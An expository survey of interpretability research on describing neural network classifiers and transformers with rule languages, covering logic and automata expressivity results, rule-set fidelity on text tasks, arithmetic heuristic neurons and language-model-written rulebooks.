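- Repeat "not very good very" ten times. The result contains every possible sequence of up to ten of these three words, if gaps are allowed, but never the phrase "not good". Inserting "not good" in the middle adds the phrase without adding any skip-gram of up to ten words.

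### Rules that look back

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both kinds of condition. Its main backward-looking operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between.

The automaton in an earlier example rejects a review after each "not" and accepts it again after each "but". In LTL, the condition for rejection is "(no 'but') since 'not'", checked just after the last word. It is true of "fun but not subtle" and false of "not subtle but fun". Skip-gram rules cannot express this condition. If a text repeats "not but" ten times, it already contains every sequence of up to ten words made from these two, so another "not" at the end changes the answer from accept to reject without adding a new skip-gram of up to ten words. N-gram rules cannot express it either, because any number of other words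 can follow the last "not".

First-order logic expresses the same conditions with variables for positions, such as "there are positions i and j, with i before j, where 'not' is at i and 'good' is at j". Kamp showed in 1968 that the two logics are equally powerful. The sets of strings they define are the star-free languages, which are built from single symbols by joining strings, combining sets and taking complements, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the example of strings that repeat "ab", which can be defined without that operator as the strings with no b at the start, no a at the end, and no "aa" or "bb" anywhere.

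### Remainders and counts

Neither logic can express whether a text contains an odd or even number of "not"s. This matters when negations cancel, as in "it is not true that the film is not good". A finite automaton can track this parity with only two states, as it did for an even number of a's.

With a fixed number of predicates, DNF can express parity, but the formula is very long. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten predicates are true. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of truth values, 512 should give "yes". Each clause has to mention all ten predicates, because flipping an omitted one would reverse the correct answer but leave the clause true. Each clause therefore covers a single combination, and the DNF needs 512 clauses. For twenty predicates, it needs 524,288. An automaton that reads the truth values one at a time needs only two states in either case.

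Just as no finite automaton can recognise brackets nested to unlimited depth, none can decide for every text whether it contains more "good"s than "bad"s. C-RASP, a dialect of RASP, handles this directly. It is equivalent to a logic in which #[φ] is the number of positions so far where φ is true, and formulas can add, subtract and compare such numbers. The comparison is then #[good] > #[bad]. Lin and Barcelo also give a formula for balanced brackets:

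#[open] = #[close] and #[ #[close] > #[open] ] = 0

The second part requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string "())(" has two of each but fails this test at its third symbol. However, C-RASP cannot express parity, so C-RASP and finite automata can each express something the other cannot.

First-order logic with majority can express both examples. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) uses a version that adds the quantifier "for at least half of all positions". This quantifier makes exact counting possible, and the logic can also read the binary digits of a number, so it can express parity as "exactly k positions contain 'not', and the last binary digit of k is 1". A variant in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) takes the majority over pairs of positions, which is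 enough to define addition and binary digits without separate symbols for them.

| Rule language | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | Contains "not" and "good" | Contains the phrase "not good" |
| N-grams | Contains the phrase "not good" | "Not" at any distance before "good" |
| Skip-grams | "Not" at any distance before "good" | Contains the phrase "not good" |
| LTL or first-order logic | No "but" since the last "not" | An odd number of "not"s |
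| Finite automata | An odd number of "not"s | More "good"s than "bad"s |
| C-RASP | More "good"s than "bad"s | An odd number of "not"s |
| First-order logic with majority | All of the above | The number of ways to match n people to n jobs, given who can do what |

Lin and Barcelo noted in 2025 that nobody knew whether even the last language includes everything that finite automata can do.

### Which rules match a transformer?

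Yang and colleagues proved that simplified transformers of a certain kind recognise exactly the languages that LTL can define, which are the star-free languages. In these transformers, each head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost. Masking hides the current position and everything on one side of it, and the network has no other information about positions.

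One half of the proof builds a network from a formula. To compute "φ since ψ", a head attends to the most recent position where φ is false or ψ is true, and returns whether ψ is true there. For the "not" and "but" rule, the head finds the most recent occurrence of either word and checks which word it is. The other half builds a formula from a network. It works because such a network can produce only finitely many activation values, however long the text is.

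Small changes to the network change what it can express. If a position can also attend to itself, as in most real transformers, the network can no longer distinguish a word from the same word repeated. With suitable wave-like position signals, the network can detect whether a text has an even length, but still not whether it contains an even number of "not"s. Extra layers always help, since for every depth some language requires one more layer.

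Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to softmax attention, which real transformers use. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies softmax attention in networks that store every number in a fixed number of bits. It keeps the strict masking and again uses no position encodings. The expressive power of these networks matches that of a smaller part of LTL, whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

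With this operator, a rule can require "not" somewhere before "good", but it cannot require "not" to come directly before it. A rule can also require a text to begin with "not", by requiring an earlier "not" with nothing before it. The class contains exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The "not" and "but" automaton can return to both of its states after leaving them, so no network of this kind can implement it for texts of every length. Hard attention can break ties by choosing the latest "not", but softmax without position information gives identical tokens equal weight in the first layer.

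Li and Cotterell then trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task with 15 combinations of random seed and learning rate, and counted the task as a success only if at least one run made no mistakes.

| Strings to accept | In the predicted class? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An a somewhere before a b | yes | 100% |
| Begins with b | yes | 100% |
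| Ends with b | no | 64.8% |
| Contains "ab" | no | 62.1% |
| Repeats "ab" | no | 87.7% |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | no | 83.4% |
| Some number of a's, then as many b's | no | 83.3% |
| Even number of b's | no | 52.1% |

The results fit the theory on every task, while an LSTM reached 100 per cent on all of them. But the theorem cannot fully explain the failures. Its proof relies on attention weights rounding down to zero when a head attends to too many positions, and Li and Cotterell point out that their strings were too short for this to happen. A network of this kind could in principle have handled strings of 500 symbols, so the difficulty probably lay in training.

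Merrill and Sabharwal show that, with a common 16-bit number format, a head can spread its attention evenly over about 67 million tokens before rounding reduces the weights to zero. With 8-bit numbers, the limit is about 2,000. They therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and prove that first-order logic with majority can express every such transformer. They do not prove the converse, and they believe that many formulas in this logic have no matching transformer.

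According to Lin and Barcelo's overview, softmax transformers with unlimited precision can do at least everything that C-RASP can. With suitable position encodings they can also compute parity, though training almost never finds such a solution. One suspected reason is that changing any single symbol reverses the answer. The difficulty of learning parity fits the experiments of Huang and colleagues, whose networks failed to generalise on Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 6. Like parity, these grammars all depend on remainders. Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted version of their own D-RASP, with rounding, defines the same functions as C-RASP.

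Unlike Li and Cotterell's networks, their networks learned nested brackets, but they also had position encodings and a start marker, which the program described earlier used for counting. Yang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which transformers learned brackets nested two deep only with a start marker. A theorem about transformers can therefore give the wrong prediction for a particular network because of a detail as small as one extra token.

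### Why the theorems do not explain a network

These theorems describe what networks of a given design could compute. Explaining a particular trained network requires knowing which formula describes it. For example, knowing that a review classifier can be expressed in first-order logic with majority quantifiers excludes a few exotic behaviours, but doesn't show whether the classifier responds to "tedious", "overlong" or the director's name.

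Some of the proofs give a recipe for turning any network into a formula. Li and Cotterell's recipe describes most steps by listing every combination of input values that leads to each output value. The proof requires only that this list be finite, but the number of possible combinations can be enormous. A layer in their experiments takes 64 numbers of 32 bits each as input, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, or more than 10⁶¹⁶.

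The parts of such a formula are also hard to interpret. Each intermediate condition has the form "dimension 17 has the value 0.25 at this position". One can replace these conditions step by step with conditions on tokens, because a value in the first layer depends only on which token is there. The resulting formula refers only to tokens, but it is even longer, and the procedure doesn't explain what dimension 17 represents. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that translating transformers into logic could help people interpret them, since every part of a formula is a constraint on the input, as in a decision tree. They leave the practical side to others.

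Another of their results shows that an exact description can explain very little. For any input, the transformer's whole answer equals one binary digit of the quotient a/b, where first-order formulas define a, b and the position of the digit. This describes the last step correctly and very compactly, but it leaves the rest of the network's computation inside the formulas for a and b.

### How much longer the rules can be

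Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, for some networks, even a better translation could not produce a short formula. They compare the size of hard-attention transformers, like those of Yang and colleagues, with the size of the smallest equivalent formula or automaton.

The proof uses texts that count in binary, such as "0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c #", continuing up to 1111. At each "#", an attention head attends to the previous "#", and the network checks that the number has increased by one. Longer numbers need only a modestly larger network, but with n digits the shortest text the network accepts has 2ⁿ blocks.

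These blocks then form one row of a grid, with each block's number giving its column, and many rows are written one after another. A head can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the cell directly above. By comparing neighbouring cells, the network can check each step of a computation written out in the grid. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a computation that counts through all numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits, so the shortest text the network accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols.

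If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, because any longer text takes it through some state twice, and the symbols read between the two visits can be removed. An equivalent automaton therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is over four billion for n = 5 and more than 10³⁸ for n = 7, while the network's size grows only polynomially with n. The smallest equivalent LTL formula and recurrent network grow exponentially with n.

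Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger, whereas the earlier translation by Yang and colleagues could produce a formula that was doubly exponentially larger. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger, so temporal rules are never much more compact than the smallest transformer for the same task, though they can be far longer.

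Compact networks are correspondingly hard to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether one of these transformers accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it requires memory exponential in the network's size. This is equivalent to checking whether the rule "reject everything" has perfect fidelity. The question is easy for deterministic automata. Lin and Barcelo report that no algorithm can answer it in every case for transformers that average over all the top-scoring positions, with unlimited precision and no information about positions.

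These are worst cases, involving networks designed to count to enormous numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training produces such compact networks, and they leave softmax attention to future work. They also suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot hold such large counters, because these might be easier to verify.

### How short can a faithful rule set be?

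Every language model in use has a maximum context length, so a table with one rule for each possible text would be a perfectly faithful rule set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷ rules for texts of just ten tokens. Because such a table exists for any model, knowing that faithful rules exist doesn't help us understand a particular model. It is more useful to ask how short the rules can be at a given level of fidelity.

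The answer depends on the rule language, and a more powerful language does not always give shorter rules.

| Condition | DNF | Automaton | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of ten answers are "yes" | 512 clauses | 2 states | Count is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| At least five of ten answers are "yes" | 252 clauses | 6 states | Count is at least 5 |
| A text contains all of ten given words | 1 clause | 1,024 states | Each of ten counts is at least 1 |

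In the last row, the words can appear in any order, so an automaton needs a separate state for each subset of the ten words that may have appeared so far, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If a method extracts that many states from a network with this behaviour, the network may look complicated even though a single clause can describe it.

No rule language can describe every possible behaviour briefly. Ten predicates have 1,024 combinations of truth values, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to those combinations, and in any language most of these assignments need a description of roughly 1,000 bits. Short rules exist only when the network's behaviour has some structure that the chosen language can express compactly.

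Accepting lower fidelity simplifies the rules for some behaviours much more than for others. If all combinations of predicate values are equally likely, a rule that ignores even one of ten predicates agrees with their parity half the time. A DNF with 256 of the 512 clauses needed to express parity exactly agrees 75 per cent of the time. By contrast, if a network answers "yes" when most of eleven predicates are true, a rule that uses just one of them agrees with it 62 per cent of the time, and each pair of predicates added to the vote increases the agreement.

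Transformers rarely learn parity, which gives some reason to hope that they behave more like a majority vote and that short approximate rules often exist. But the theorems don't indicate which networks have such rules. Huang and colleagues had to search for a shorter program and test it against their most-frequent-character network to learn that three lines were enough.

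## Why do rule sets fail on rich, context-dependent text?

A short rule set can match a classifier much more closely on some tasks than on others. Gao and colleagues built 16-variable scorecards from internal features. These matched 98.3 per cent of the classifier's answers on spam text messages, 75.0 per cent on sarcasm and 66.0 per cent on HateXplain, a set of social-media posts labeled hateful, offensive or normal.

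| Task | Always the most common answer | 16 words | 16 internal variables | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 97% |
| Formal or informal style | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% | 78% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% | 78% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 64% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% | 45% |
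| HateXplain | 47.7% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 35% |

The last column gives the distance the internal scorecard covers between always giving the most common answer and perfect agreement.

Spam is easy to capture with rules because a single cue, such as "click" or "cash", is good evidence of spam in almost any message. On the data used for extraction, one internal variable was enough to match the spam classifier 90 per cent of the time. Toxicity needed two variables and formality three, while no pair of variables was enough for film reviews, tweets or sarcasm.

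Sarcasm often depends on how parts of a text combine. "Great, another delay" contains no sarcastic word, but it praises a misfortune. Suppose a classifier calls a text sarcastic if it praises something bad or complains about something good. Let c₁ be 1 for praise and 0 for complaint, and let c₂ be 1 if the subject is bad and 0 if it is good. To match the classifier, a scorecard b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ would have to be positive when c₁ and c₂ are equal and not positive when they differ. So b and b + w₁ + w₂ would both be positive, while neither b + w₁ nor b + w₂ would be. This is impossible because both pairs add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, which would have to be positive for the first pair and not positive for the second.

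Adding up weights is only part of the problem. AND/OR rules can express this pattern, but rules with up to five of the same variables matched the sarcasm classifier on only 69.3 per cent of texts, while a plain network with 33 million parameters matched it on 90.2 per cent. The classifier's answers were therefore regular enough to copy, but 16 yes-or-no variables did not capture the regularity.

The evidence from HateXplain is weaker. The classifier was right on only 62.2 per cent of posts, so some of its answers may be close to arbitrary, and no readable rule would reproduce those. Internal variables also did barely better than ordinary words on this dataset.

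### Every exception needs another rule

There can be a great many rules about combinations of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ordered triples. Most never occur or don't affect the model's output, but an extraction method has to find the ones that do. A thousand reviews of 200 tokens each contain at most about 20 million ordered pairs, less than 1 per cent of those possible, so a rule about an unusual pair may have only one supporting example or none.

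Exceptions make the rules longer still. Suppose "great" makes a review positive unless the review also contains both "actors" and "wasted", or one of nine other such pairs. A decision list needs 11 rules, one for each exception and one for "great". In DNF, each exception becomes "'actors' is absent or 'wasted' is absent", and every clause must contain one of the two conditions for each of the ten pairs, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses. Exceptions can also have exceptions, since "not" reverses "great" in "not a great film" but leaves it positive in "not only great but moving".

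Internal features reduce the number of conditions by grouping different wordings, but large models have very many features. Even for GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues' analysis had more than 600 million possible pairs of features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, which would allow more than 10¹⁵ pairs.

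### Thousands of small rules for arithmetic

Subtraction has a short, exact procedure, but a language model may not use it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced activations with values from other sums to find the parts of the network that affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the second half of the network, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

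Many of these neurons are active for a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. So 158 gets the highest total score, although no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

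They found a matching pattern for 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The match was often loose, because a neuron qualified if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the sums that fitted the pattern. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums with that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. It did not fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answers.

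This kind of computation is hard to turn into a rule set. An explanation would be a scorecard with thousands of entries for each operation, and a reader could not predict errors from the patterns alone. Sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less, which depends on the strength of each activation. Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons rather than replacing them with their labels, so their ablations do not measure how well the labels would reproduce the model's answers.

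Fewer rules pass a stricter test, in which a rule must predict, on held-out data, when ablating an activation will change the model's behaviour. Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential activations in three models, but only 23 per cent of them had a rule that did this reliably.

Later work supports the idea of many partial heuristics. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of errors in addition and subtraction, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

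On average, only 30.6 per cent of the neurons shared across the three formats had exactly the same types of pattern in each, although the types overlapped substantially. A rule that correctly describes a neuron for "17 + 25" may therefore need changing for a word problem about apples.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found partial cues in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on

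margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units. Here the margin is about 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. If a model converted both lengths to the same unit, the margin should predict how strongly it prefers one answer.

| What predicts Qwen3-4B's preference (metric lengths) | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
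|---|---|---|
| The margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| All the partial cues tested | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Only whether the first number is larger and whether the first unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The percentages are shares of the variation in the model's preference. A rule set that compared lengths correctly would seem accurate on most questions but would describe the model badly on close ones, where the model makes most of its mistakes. In the last row, though, two simple cues describe much of this behaviour, so a model that relies on heuristics can sometimes still be summarised.

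The many arithmetic heuristics may also be parts of a more orderly computation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models process the units, tens and hundreds in separate circuits, and suggests that the heuristic neurons are single-neuron approximations of steps in those circuits. If so, describing neurons one at a time would make the computation look more fragmented than it is. The evidence for this is a small qualitative study of one model.

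*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found less order in a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The last digit of each number being added was readable from the model's activations at the answer position, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. The paper concludes that training on a limited range can produce structure that is useful within that range without producing a procedure that works beyond it.

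### The same review under different prompts

A prompt can teach a general-purpose language model a new task or change the meaning of a label without changing any weights. This ability, called in-context learning, creates a problem for rule sets that mostly doesn't arise with classifiers trained for a single task.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested how far eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters would follow examples with deliberately wrong labels. In the sentiment tasks, the prompt contained positive reviews marked "NEG" and negative ones marked "POS", followed by a new review to label. With eight correctly labeled examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label for 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences. With eight flipped examples, it gave the true label for 47.4 per cent and the flipped label for the other 52.6 per cent.

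A rule set whose conditions concern only the review can't follow this change. Suppose two prompts are equally common and lead to different answers on a share d of reviews. The rules give the same answer under both prompts, so they must disagree with the model under at least one of them whenever its answers differ. Their fidelity is therefore at most

1 − d/2

Llama's accuracy fell by 45.1 points between the two prompts, so its answer changed on at least 45.1 per cent of the sentences. A rule set based on the sentence alone gives the same answer under both prompts, so even a very long one could match Llama's answers at most about 77 per cent of the time across the two.

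When the examples in the prompt have flipped labels, Llama gives the true label for 47.4 per cent of reviews and the reversed label for 52.6 per cent. Adding the condition "if the examples have flipped labels, reverse the answer" would therefore not work for Llama, though it would for a model that switched completely. Good rules would have to predict which reviews Llama reverses.

Researchers disagree about how well small models can learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the usual meaning of labels in models of this size, and cites a 2023 finding that only very large models learned flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, could learn them. However, it measured improvement as examples were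 added, which is easier to achieve than a complete reversal. In both studies the examples changed the models' answers, so rules that ignore the examples cannot fully account for those answers.

Labels can also be arbitrary. A prompt might mark complaints "blue" and praise "seven". A rule that ends in a fixed label would need a separate version for each of the billions of possible pairs of labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle this task:

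1. At each label in the prompt, the network stores which label it is.
2. Attention heads in the middle layers add the class of the example before it, such as "complaint".
3. At the new text, heads in the upper layers look for stored classes that match the new text's class, and copy the labels found there.

Another signal records whether any label has appeared more than once. Without this signal, the heads in the third step attend to the start of the prompt and do not favour any label.

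The whole procedure can be written as one rule with a variable, "give the label attached to an earlier example of the same class". The list-copying program described earlier works similarly, by finding a match and returning what goes with it. A rule language with such a lookup can therefore handle arbitrary labels, as long as the prompt is part of the rule's input. However, the rule does not explain how the network recognizes that two differently worded texts belong to the same class, such as complaints.

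### Language models that write the rules

One response to these problems is to use richer predicates. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) has a language model write regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "one or two digits, then a month, then a year". The system tests the patterns on held-out examples, shows the language model some of the mistakes and asks for changes. It keeps a change only if F1 does not fall or precision improves. Once the patterns are final, the system runs them without the language model.

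One study used RuleChef to find personal information in court decisions. When the language model wrote all the patterns in one attempt, F1 was 74.2 per cent for dates, quantities and codes but only 7.4 per cent for names, organisations and other categories that depend on meaning. Repeated correction raised the 7.4 per cent to 47.8 per cent, with just nine patterns in total. Asking the language model to find the same information directly gave 57.4 per cent.

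Readable patterns are easy to repair. For example, one pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". After a person pointed this out in one sentence, F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 per cent.

On customer questions to a bank, RuleChef's 126 patterns were right 97.6 per cent of the time when they applied, but covered only 62.5 per cent of the questions. Their F1 was 75.1 per cent, compared with 98.0 for the language model. None of these scores measures fidelity, because RuleChef learned the patterns from true labels in order to solve the task.

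RuleChef also has an "observation mode", which imitates an existing model by learning from its answers. From 50 of the language model's answers, it learned 40 patterns that covered 49.5 per cent of the bank questions with a precision of 96.0 per cent. The language model was right on 98 per cent of the questions, so the patterns must usually have agreed with it where they applied. They gave no answer to the other half of the questions, which are probably less formulaic.

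Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*, go further and write the rules in ordinary English. Their system, eXTC, starts with an empty rulebook. A language model proposes an exception when a rule gives the wrong answer, and a new rule when no rule applies and the default answer is wrong. A search then selects a small set of rules that works well on separate validation examples.

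One rule for hospital records predicts that a patient will return if the hospital discharges them before their biopsy results arrive and they have a specialist appointment within weeks. The rule does not apply when there is no confirmed disease. That exception would be very hard to detect in free text with a search pattern, so another language model, gpt-4.1-mini, decides whether each rule applies.

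| Macro-F1 | Claims about contracts | Acceptance of academic papers | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini without the rulebook | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Final model with 4 billion parameters | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rulebook comes from true labels rather than a network's answers. The smaller model learns from the rules by training on reasoning that gpt-4.1-mini writes using the rulebook. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then improves the smaller model further.

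The final model is no longer given the rulebook. Zhou and colleagues argue from a case study that it still follows the rules, but their main results do not measure how often its answers match the rulebook's. They designed the last stage of training to take the model beyond the original rules, so the two probably disagree on some documents, although they also describe adding what the model learned on hard cases to the rulebook. Applying both to the same documents and counting how often their answers match would show how well the rulebook describes the model.

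### When a language model judges the condition

A condition such as "there is no confirmed disease" is easy to read, but eXTC relies on gpt-4.1-mini to decide whether it is true, so the predicate is now opaque, as the network was. In the extreme case, the rule "if the network would answer yes, answer yes" has perfect fidelity and explains nothing. For a sarcasm classifier, "if the text is sarcastic, answer yes" explains almost as little. The condition "the text praises a delay" is more informative because it makes a more specific claim about what the classifier responds to.

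People can also check narrow conditions by judging whether each one holds in a sample of texts and comparing their judgments with the language model's. Small differences add up, however. If the model agrees with people on 95 per cent of judgments about each of three conditions, and its errors are independent, it agrees on all three only 86 per cent of the time. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with another model could also change the rulebook's answers, even if the rules stayed the same. And since a prompt can change how a language model uses a label, an instruction hidden in a document might change how it judges a condition.

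### The gap in scale

Researchers have extracted rules mainly from models much smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026. The studies that used the largest models examined the narrowest behaviours.

| What researchers extracted | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Complete programs | Small transformers trained on a single task |
| Skip-gram rules for attention features | GPT-2 small, with 12 layers |
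| Scorecards of 16 internal variables | About 4 billion parameters |
| Rules for the effects of single activations | 7 billion parameters |
| Cues for comparing two quantities | 32 billion parameters |
| Patterns for arithmetic neurons | 70 billion parameters |

Size may matter less for a model that has learned one narrow task. Gao and colleagues tested six classifiers with about 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on four tasks, and fidelity stayed between 77.3 and 95.3 per cent. But those classifiers all choose from a few labels, while the strongest models write long documents and carry out multi-step tasks, under instructions that vary by user.

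The developers of the strongest models generally do not publish the models' sizes or weights, so the gap cannot be measured exactly. Without the weights, outside researchers can fit rules to a closed model's outputs, as Sovrano did with GPT-4o, but they cannot ablate its activations to test whether a rule describes a cause of those outputs.
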